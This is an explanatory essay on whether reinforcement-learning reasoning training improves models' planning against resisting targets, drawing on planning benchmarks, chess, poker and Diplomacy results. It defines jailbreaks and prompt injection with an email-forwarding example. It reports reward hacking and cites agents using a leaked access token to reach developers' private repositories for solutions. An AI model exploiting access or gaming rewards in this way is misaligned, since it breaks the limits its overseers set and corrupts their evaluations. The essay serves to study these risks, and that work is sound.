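# Does training AI models to reason make them better at planning attacks on other systems?

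## How reasoning models are trained, and what might carry over

A reasoning model is a language model trained through reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It practises mostly on mathematics and code, where a program can easily check the answer. This makes it better at problems that take many steps. Planning an attack on a computer network or another AI model also takes many steps, but whether the skill carries over has to be tested. The question became pressing in February 2026, when Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver reported in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* that reasoning models given only written instructions could get other language models to set aside their safety rules.

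### From predicting text to working through problems

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a detailed account of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that the largest was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens from web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, including whatever the text contained about software flaws or persuasion.

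Developers then train the model further to make it useful. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it worked answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For chat assistants, the score has usually come from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with reasoning tasks, many of which have an outcome that a program can check. Researchers call a score based on such a check a verifiable reward, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on these rewards as the dominant way to produce reasoning models.

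The reward usually depends on the final answer, but the model reaches that answer through written-out reasoning, also called a chain of thought. The model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has written, so it can use intermediate results in later steps. Before 2024, researchers had found that simply asking a model to think step by step improved its answers. Reinforcement learning improves the steps. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model o1, reported that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one was not working. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per question. OpenAI describes the training of its 2026 model GPT-5.6 in much the same terms, and lists reinforcement learning among the lines of work behind the later GPT-6 Astra.

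*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a fuller account of the procedure. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. A template instructed the model to write its reasoning before its answer. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the output followed that format, and DeepSeek placed no other constraint on the reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also grew longer and began to include checks on earlier steps, which nobody had specified.

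### One training update, worked through

DeepSeek used a rule called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to update the model based on its scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative that uses fewer computing resources than an older method, which needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead draws several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

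Suppose the model produces four answers to a problem and one of them is right. The checker assigns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around that mean, is √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4], or about 0.433. GRPO then gives each answer an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

For the right answer this is 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and for each wrong answer it is −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so an unnecessary step in the right answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Over many thousands of problems, training strengthens the habits that appear more often in right answers than in wrong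 ones. DeepSeek's version also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when *k* of *G* answers are right, the strength of the update is proportional to the standard deviation, √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*. The update is strongest when half the answers are right and falls to zero when all are right or all are wrong. If a model solves a given problem a quarter of the time, about 32% of groups of four answers will be all right or all wrong, and training on such a group doesn't change the model. A problem that the model never solves has no effect, however many answers the developer draws. The model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally by chance before this kind of training can make it solve the problem often.

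### What the training tasks contain

This reward does not involve an opponent. DeepSeek's reasoning problems consisted of 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest questions, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. None of these problems changes in response to what the model does. For example, the test cases for a program stay the same after the model's code fails them. DeepSeek also trained the finished R1 model on general questions, which had no adversary either, and scored the answers with models trained to judge helpfulness and harmlessness.

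More recent training is less static. The *K2-Horizon* team trained separate copies of its largest model on search, office-style knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, using the same advantage formula and up to 128 attempts per task. In the tool-use tasks, the model acts over many turns in a working software environment, sometimes with another language model playing the user. The model then has to allow for the user's replies when it decides what to do next. However, the simulated user's role is to answer questions and supply information, and the team does not describe it as trying to make the model fail.

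The checker that scores a model's answers may be the nearest thing to an adversary in such training. DeepSeek did not use neural-network judges for its reasoning tasks because models in training tend to find outputs that score well without being right, which is called reward hacking. *K2-Horizon* reports a related problem, in which an access token in the test environments initially let agents into the developers' private code repositories, where they could find solutions to their tasks. A model may therefore get some practice at exploiting flawed systems even when nobody set them up as targets. It is hard to say how much, and developers try to fix such flaws when they notice them.

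### Planning against something that resists

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by working out beforehand what each will lead to. Adversarial planning is planning against a system that responds, and that its makers built to resist or that has its own reasons to. The attacker is the model that tries to cause a failure, and the target is the system in which it tries to cause it. Researchers have studied three kinds of target:

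- other AI models, which resist through safety training and through filters that their developers place around them
- software and computer networks, which resist through access controls and monitoring, and through the people who respond to alarms
- opponents in games, who resist by playing to win.

Attacks on AI models come in two main forms. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its safety training should make it refuse, such as instructions for a crime. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone not entitled to give them. For example, an assistant that handles email may open a stranger's message that tells it to forward the user's files. Forwarding files can be an ordinary request, so the assistant's only mistake is obeying the stranger. A single attack can combine both forms.

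Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, which means little unless they say whether it is the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success and the attacker makes 50 attempts at every goal, the success rate is 5% by attempts and about 92% by goals. The rate by attempts is more useful to a defender who can block an attacker after one failure, and the rate by goals is more useful to a defender who cannot.

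An attacker model's ability, or what it can do when it tries, is also distinct from its willingness, or what it does when asked or left to itself. Developers can change willingness while leaving ability much the same. For example, OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make its refusals more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. The same model then turns down more requests. An experiment in which an attacker model declines to take part therefore measures its willingness and may reveal very little about its ability. To measure ability, developers often use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training.

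### The argument for transfer

Transfer is a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. The case that reasoning training transfers to attacks, and that more attacks will succeed as a result, rests on four premises:

1. Reasoning training improves planning.
2. The improvement reaches tasks that were not part of the training.
3. Attacking a system that resists uses the same planning, together with a picture of the target and, often, persuasion.
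4. Neither the attacker's refusals nor the target's own progress cancels the gain.

The conclusion depends on all four, though each can be partly true, or be true for networks but not for games. Disproving one would not show that reasoning models are harmless, because a model could attack well using knowledge from pre-training, or because its developer trained it directly on security tasks.

OpenAI described o1 as breaking problems into parts and abandoning approaches that fail. Much of planning consists of these habits, and the reward favours them whenever they lead to right answers, so there is reason to expect reasoning models to plan better. Evidence against premise 1 would be a reasoning model that did no better than the model it started from on planning puzzles whose every step a program can check, or whose advantage disappeared as the plans grew longer. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*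 (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve or makes it more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. If the original model finds the same plan once in a hundred attempts, training has made it more reliable. That helps an attacker a great deal if failures set off an alarm, but much less if the attacker can retry freely.

Premise 2 is the claim of transfer in the strict sense. Flat or falling scores on unfamiliar tasks after reasoning training would count against it, as would gains that disappear in a fair comparison. Fair comparisons are hard to arrange. The finished R1 model, for example, went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning, some of it on general conversation and safety, and any of these could explain a difference between R1 and an ordinary chat model. To test the premise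 cleanly, researchers would give a model only reasoning training, then compare it with the original version on tasks that the training left out.

An attack also requires skills that solving an equation does not. The attacker must predict what the target will accept, notice or do next, and revise that prediction after each response. If the target is a language model or a person with a password, the attacker may also have to be persuasive. Hagendorff and colleagues credit reasoning models with built-in abilities in both planning and persuasion, so it is unclear how much each contributes to a successful attack. Premise 3 would be weaker if attackers with better planning scores were no more successful once experimenters held knowledge and persuasive skill equal, or if a fixed script that ignored the target's responses worked as well as a plan. The importance of planning may differ by target,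 since persuasion is of little use in finding a flaw in a program.

Premise 4 links the ability to plan attacks to actual harm, and there are reasons to doubt it. A model with good refusal training may decline to act as an attacker. Targets also improve, and OpenAI reported in 2024 that teaching o1-preview to reason about its safety rules made it harder to jailbreak. But *DeepSeek-R1* warns that better reasoning can make a jailbroken model's harmful plans more workable, and that anyone can fine-tune a publicly available model in ways that weaken its safeguards. The premise would be weaker if refusals held up against determined users, including those who can retrain the model, or if attacks succeeded no more often when attacker and target were both a generation newer. In either case, reasoning training could have made models better at planning attacks without making successful attacks more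 common.

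## Planning alone and planning against an opponent

The argument for transfer starts from the premise that reasoning training improves planning. Researchers have mostly tested planning on puzzles in which nothing changes unless the planner acts. On these puzzles, the best reasoning models now match specialized planning programs. Results against opponents are more mixed, partly because an opponent changes what the planner has to work out.

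### What counts as planning

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a planning problem as having five parts: the possible states of the world, the starting state, the goal states, the available actions, and a rule that gives the state each action leads to. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state. Suppose a truck and a package are both in Paris and the package has to reach London. Loading the package, driving to London and unloading it is a plan, but driving to London before loading the package is not, because the package stays in Paris.

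Most sequences of actions fail, and with four possible actions at each step, there are about 4.3 billion sequences of 16 steps. A planner therefore has to search by considering an action, working out the resulting state, considering what it could do from there, and dropping sequences that look unpromising.

A model can give a correct answer without searching. It may recall the solution, or a standard method for that kind of puzzle, from its pre-training text. It may also succeed through persistence, if it can act, see what happens and start again. Recall and persistence can both help an attacker, but neither involves working out the consequences of an action beforehand. Experimenters can exclude persistence by asking for the whole plan at once and giving the model no feedback. Recall is harder to exclude, and experimenters usually try to do so by generating new puzzles and disguising familiar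 ones.

### Tests in a fixed world

*PlanBench* (2022) is a widely used set of planning tests for language models. In Blocksworld, its best-known puzzle, the planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. GPT-4, which had no reasoning training, failed most of the Blocksworld tests. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported that OpenAI's newly released o1 solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems, which involved three to five blocks and needed plans of 2 to 16 steps.

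The same experiment included disguised versions of the puzzle, which kept its logic but renamed its actions and objects. A planner that used only the logic would score the same on every version. o1 solved 52.8% of the problems in one disguised version and 37.3% when the names were random strings. Earlier models had solved a few per cent of the first and none of the second. So o1 could do some planning without familiar words, but it relied heavily on them. Its accuracy also fell quickly on a set of 110 harder problems with ordinary names.

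These results are now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on much harder problems, and they have since added models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld, truck deliveries and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three dedicated planners, which are search programs with no language model, for up to 30 minutes each per task.

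| Planner or model | Tasks solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Tasks solved, disguised names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (dedicated planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (dedicated planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (dedicated planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

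Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the dedicated planners, and it solved only 14 fewer tasks with random names than with ordinary ones. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure despite the random names, so it may have remembered something useful about them. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved 141 tasks with ordinary names and 134 with random ones, so recall of the domain cannot explain most of its success.

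A model can also apply a memorized method to a new task. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, which always works and needs little search. The language models did best in domains with repetitive action patterns. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, one such domain, but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34. The dedicated planners also need far less computing power, typically solving a task within seconds on one processor core, but somebody must first write out the states and actions in a formal language.

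Corrêa and colleagues think that reasoning training is the likely cause of the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. Older results mostly fit this explanation. On 1,280 planning tasks, Yao and colleagues measured scores of 58.6% for o1, 51.3% for o3-mini and 44.3% for DeepSeek-R1. The non-reasoning models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 20.6% and 8.8%. The smaller reasoning model o1-mini is an exception, at 13.2%. These results make the first premise very plausible for fixed worlds, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from reasoning training alone, because the models are different products.

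### What an opponent adds

In one game, two players start with ten stones and take turns removing one, two or three. Whoever takes the last stone wins. A person playing alone could easily remove all the stones, because any sequence of moves that adds up to ten would work, such as three, three, three and one.

Against an opponent, she has to reason backward from the end of the game. A player who faces one, two or three stones can take them all and win. A player who faces four loses to good play, because any move leaves one, two or three for the other side. A player who faces five, six or seven wins by leaving four. Eight is another losing pile, because every move leaves five, six or seven. In general, a pile is winning if at least one move leaves the opponent a losing pile, and losing if every move leaves a winning one.

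| Stones left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning move | take 1 | take 2 | take 3 | none | take 1 | take 2 | take 3 | none | take 1 | take 2 |

The first player should therefore take two and leave eight. Whether the opponent then takes one, two or three, she takes enough to bring their two moves to a total of four. This leaves four, and the same rule wins from there. A player who ignores the opponent's reply might take three because that empties the table fastest. But that leaves seven, so the opponent can take three and leave her with four, the position she should have left for the opponent.

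The winning player needs a strategy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation the opponent can bring about, rather than a fixed sequence of moves. The opponent can reply in three ways to her first move and three ways to her second, so she has to be ready for nine lines of play. Chess has far too many lines of play to list.

In the stones game, everything is visible and the best move is the same against every opponent. In other games, playing well also depends on predicting the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random with equal chances will on average win as often as she loses, even against a weak opponent. To do better, she has to anticipate the opponent's moves, and any pattern in her own play lets the opponent do the same to her. An attack on a computer system can require both working out good moves and predicting the opponent, because defenders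 respond and hide information.

### Chess

In chess, both players see the whole board, and engines can grade every move. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), 44 language models each played 30 games against a program that picks legal moves at random. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the other models won 0.7%. Much of this gap has little to do with planning, because the other models lost 71.9% of their games by failing to return a valid action in the required format, compared with 24.4% for the reasoning models.

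The quality of the moves is better evidence of planning ability. A move counted as a blunder if it lowered the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, blundered on 31.3% of its moves. The reasoning model o4-mini blundered on 11.2% at low reasoning effort and 4.2% at medium. The improvement between those two settings must come from longer reasoning, since the model is the same.

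*ChessArena* (2025) also compared the same models under rules that allowed or forbade written reasoning. The models played much worse when it was forbidden. Both experiments show that written reasoning helps against an opponent. They cannot show what reasoning training contributed, because they vary how much a model reasons during the game, after its training is finished.

Even with reasoning, these models were weak chess players. None of the models in *ChessArena* could beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like a human amateur. Kolasani and colleagues estimated an Elo rating of 758 for OpenAI's o3 at low effort, slightly above the average for users of a popular chess website. Elo ratings are calculated from game results, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 91%.

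Another test rated o3 much higher. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, opened the Game Arena in August 2025 to rank models by playing them against each other. o3 won all three of its matches 4–0 in the opening exhibition, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. For the full ranking, each pair of models played at least 40 matches, with positions given as text and no tools. Chessdom reported an estimated human rating of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4, which came second. o3's rating was 928 points above the estimate from *LLM CHESS*. If both figures were on the same scale, the higher-rated version of o3 would score more than 99% against the lower-rated one. The two tests differed in reasoning effort, harness and rating method, so neither rating measures o3 independently of its set-up.

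Kolasani and colleagues measured some of these harness effects. In their standard set-up, the model had to request the board and the list of legal moves before it moved. When the experimenters put this information in the prompt and left moving as the only action, o4-mini's score against the random player rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, counting a draw as half a win. No model in the experiment gained more than this from extra reasoning effort. Removing the list of legal moves cut Grok 3 Mini's score from 61.7% to 36.7%, but raised o4-mini's to 86.7%. Each setting had only 30 games, so chance could explain the smaller differences. The models could not alter the board in any of these set-ups, so cheating, which a later section covers, does not explain the wins.

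Chess is also an imperfect test of planning because models can play partly from memory. Published games and opening theory are common in pre-training text, so a model can play a decent opening without looking ahead. A random opponent soon leads the game away from known positions, but two strong models can follow a familiar line for many moves. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Game Arena's chess ranking. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) says they use pattern recognition to narrow the search and that their reasoning refers to familiar ideas such as king safety. Strong human players do this too, but it makes remembered patterns hard to distinguish from new planning.

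### Card games and hidden information

Testing models on new games reduces the chance that they are relying on memorized play. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that generates the rules of two-player betting games with cards. In one game, each player holds three cards from an eight-card deck, can risk a chip to look at an opposing card, and may later have to choose between pressing, holding and bluffing. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, so neither had the better cards overall.

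The researchers also compared high and low reasoning effort in four model families, on identical deals and against the same opponents. All four won more chips at higher effort. The gains ranged from 0.06 chips per game for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was large enough to rule out chance. For comparison, the best and worst models differed by about three chips per game. On this evidence, longer reasoning probably helps against an opponent, but only a little for most of these models.

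For 27 of the games, the researchers could calculate a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. In games like these, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows the equilibrium strategy on both sides cannot lose on average. Five frontier models broke even against this strategy. GPT-6 Astra made no measurable error in 99.1% of its decisions. The hardest games were too large to solve, so these results come mostly from easier ones.

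The models were not as good at working out how a particular opponent played. In another experiment, they faced programs with fixed strategies, which the researchers either described to them or kept hidden. Describing the strategy improved their results by about 0.72 chips per game. GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 against hidden strategies and about 1 against disclosed ones, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible response) to 1 (the best). The researchers also had a language model grade the players' written reasoning. Reasoning about later stages of the game was associated with better results where those stages mattered, but reasoning about the opponent was not. However, each match was a single deal, so the models had very little to learn from, whereas an attacker who can probe a target repeatedly has more information.

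Full-sized poker is much harder. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested models at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a poker program that plays close to a Nash equilibrium. Each model played 5,000 hands with no tools, and a statistical correction removed most of the luck. The best model, GPT-5.3 with extra-high reasoning effort, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). A player who folds every hand loses 64.6, while a strong professional typically wins about 5 against human opponents.

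| Model or fixed rule | Big blinds lost per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 |
| Folding every hand | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 107.9 |
| GPT-4 | 136.2 |

Reasoning models clearly do better here than GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The two results for GPT-5.3 differ by only 2.2, which is within the margin of error, so the last increase in reasoning effort made little or no difference. The gap between GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 reflects size as well as reasoning, because Mini is a smaller model.

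The models' errors show where their planning failed. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as suited, and the mistake then affected the rest of the hand. The models also considered each hand separately, without considering what range of hands their bets would suggest to an opponent. GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first shared cards only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could tell that it held one. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to the player it faces, so it did not exploit such habits. The models would probably lose more to an opponent that did.

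The harness matters in poker as well. *Poker Arena* (2026) ran 50 tournaments among seven models and compared play with and without a memory that lasted from hand to hand. Memory helped GPT, hurt Kimi and left Claude unchanged. *PokerSkill* (2026), which gives models a library of poker advice, includes a control that studies of attackers could copy. It tests each model with and without the library, and also tests the library with a fixed rule choosing the actions instead of a language model. Anything that version achieves comes from the harness, not from a model's planning.

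### Negotiation, deception and crises

Against some opponents, a model can also use persuasion. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate, then write their orders in secret and reveal them together, so promises are easy to break. Yao and colleagues had models play it with and without negotiation. In four-player games, o1 finished with 17 supply centres, the game's measure of strength, without negotiation and 10 with it. GPT-4o rose from 15 to 17 with negotiation, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 16. Other players accepted o1's proposals more often than any other model's, so a lack of persuasive skill does not explain its drop. The researchers suggest that heavy social interaction disrupted its planning.

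*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a later experiment, found a similar pattern. Each model played 20 games as France, with three rounds of negotiation per turn. The two best were o3 and Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Without negotiation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points of game score, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With negotiation, its lead was 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. o3 may have passed up moves that would have broken its agreements. In both experiments, the stronger planner had less of an advantage once the players could talk, which suggests that persuasion and alliances can matter more than looking ahead.

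Werewolf is played almost entirely by talking. A few players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them from what they say and how they vote. The Game Arena added it in early 2026 and has each model play both sides, so the score covers both deceiving others and detecting deception. Kelly reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led this ranking too, and that both detected when players' votes contradicted their public claims. The ranking only compares models with each other, so it does not show how well they would play against people.

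In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, which lasted 329 turns in total. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides then acted at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne placed them on a scale that rises to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of them.

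Claude won the most games against the other models, with eight wins in twelve games, while GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini four. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At middle levels of escalation, it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases, and its opponents did not adjust even though they had a record of its past behaviour. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of the opponent's next action missed by an average of 85 points.

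GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. Its earlier restraint had led its rivals to expect more of the same. In one game, Claude was well ahead on the second-to-last turn and treated GPT-5.2's caution as weakness, but GPT-5.2 then escalated sharply and won. The defeats without a deadline may therefore reflect GPT-5.2's restraint rather than a limit on its ability to plan.

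The crises give weaker evidence about planning than the card games do. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. In some games the simulation randomly replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. The harness also required every model to forecast the opponent's move before acting, which the models might not have done unprompted. Payne did not test the same models with reasoning turned down. Still, the transcripts show that current models can form expectations about an opponent, act on them and mislead the other side. They also show that an accurate picture of an opponent's past behaviour can be a poor guide when the opponent's situation changes.

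### From fixed worlds to opponents

Yao and colleagues ran the best direct check on whether planning skill predicts skill against opponents, giving the same nine models both fixed planning problems and games. o1 produced valid plans for 58.6% of the problems, but neither it nor any other model managed a draw against strong programs at Connect Four or chess. At tic-tac-toe, o1 drew 70% of its games. GPT-4-turbo drew 60% despite solving only 5.6% of the planning problems, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 44.3% and drew just 10%.

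No model drew a game of chess or Connect Four, so the quality of the moves is more informative. Across the nine models, planning accuracy correlates at about 0.77 with the share of chess moves that were among the solver's top three. The equivalent figure for Connect Four is about −0.1, and the correlation with draws at tic-tac-toe is about 0.1. Connect Four offers at most seven moves per turn, so the top three include a large share of the options and the measure separates models poorly. Nine models are also too few for a precise estimate, and all of them date from early 2025 or before. The chess figure suggests a real connection, but the other two games do not show it.

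Gemini 3.1 Pro illustrates the gap among newer models. It solved more planning tasks than the dedicated planners and was among the top four models in Shadarevian and colleagues' card games, but at full-sized poker it lost almost twice as much as GPT-5.3. Kolasani and colleagues similarly found only a moderate correlation between models' scores in chess and on a competitive programming test.

Skill against one opponent predicts skill against another more reliably. Shadarevian and colleagues built six further games, including a board game, a market and a contract negotiation. The models' ranking in the betting games correlated at 0.95 with their ranking in these six. The correlation was still 0.90 after the researchers controlled for each model's place on LMArena, a general leaderboard based on people's votes for chatbot answers. A developer who wants to know how well a model plans against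 resistance will therefore learn more from testing it against opponents than from its general scores or puzzle results.

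## How training on one task can change performance on another

The second premise of the argument for transfer is that reasoning training also improves performance on tasks it did not include. Researchers test this by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself rather than with a different product.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point in training. Transfer is the difference between two checkpoints' scores on a task that the training between them did not include:

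transfer = score after training − score before training

If a model wins 20% of its card games before training on mathematics and 26% afterwards, the transfer is 6 percentage points. If the score falls, the transfer is negative, and researchers often call this forgetting. The harness, reasoning effort and number of attempts have to be the same in both tests, or the difference will also include their effects.

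A gain on another task can come from better formatting habits rather than better reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the changes inside a model during training and found that formatting habits changed first and reasoning improved more slowly. Such habits can matter a lot, since models without reasoning training lost most of their chess games by failing to return a valid action.

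Researchers trained models on one category of task in *Gym-V*, a collection of visual puzzles and games, and tested them on others. *Gym-V* (2026) reports that in the cases where performance fell most, training had taught the models a default strategy that worked on the practice tasks but was wrong for the new ones.

### Choosing a strategy or acquiring one

A strategy here is a general way of tackling a problem, such as searching ahead, splitting the problem into cases or recalling a known answer. Training can raise a model's score by giving it a strategy it could not use before or by making it more likely to use a strategy it already had. A single success rate cannot distinguish these two effects, so researchers also measure how well the model does when given many attempts.

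Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt solves a problem, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts does. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each attempt, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with two problems:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
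|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more reliable, but it can no longer solve problem B. If training only makes existing strategies more common, the original model should catch up as *N* grows. If the trained model stays ahead, it may have acquired a new strategy.

Pass@N is a limited test of this. A language model gives every possible text some small probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually produce any solution. "Cannot solve" therefore only means "did not solve in *N* attempts". A model that fails a problem 1,024 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 0.3%.

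### The dispute over what reasoning training adds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Pass@N to question whether reasoning training teaches models anything new. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models did better with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

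Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems each had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The original model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions in a check of only two problems. They concluded that reasoning training makes models more often use reasoning they could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems they solve. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, widened that range.

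*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports a similar result for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training corrected its answers to 29 problems, and the original version solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would change the result. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team argued it would, because earlier runs had ended before new abilities could develop fully, and that the team showed prolonged training could reach new kinds of solution.

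Yao, Yu and their co-authors also explain why the length of training might matter. On average, an update changes the score of a possible next token in proportion to how often the model already picks it. Early training therefore mostly strengthens good steps that are already common, and barely changes a better but rare step. Once the common steps are close to their maximum probability, they stop gaining, and the rare step can gain whenever the model produces it.

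*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes such a run. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight stages, using about 16,000 hours of processor time. Several times they replaced the reference copy that keeps a model close to its starting point. Pass@1 rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The model had practised both kinds of task, and it may have either learned new strategies or become better at choosing among those it already had.

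*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models can gain and lose solutions at the same time. Training often samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (Pass@256) is 1 − (7/8)^256, or almost exactly 1. More practice on that problem can barely raise its Pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers more alike, and rare solutions to other problems can disappear.

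The researchers then tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more of the other problems stopped being solvable, so overall Pass@256 fell. When the researchers trained only on problems for which all eight answers were wrong, Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's. A model learns nothing from such problems under the GRPO rule, but the researchers' version penalises the wrong answers, which moves probability towards answers the model has not yet tried.

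Outside help has a larger effect. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified the problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 attempts. They gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these, continued with reinforcement learning, and ran this cycle three times. Across five models, Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary reasoning training lowered it by 0.5 points.

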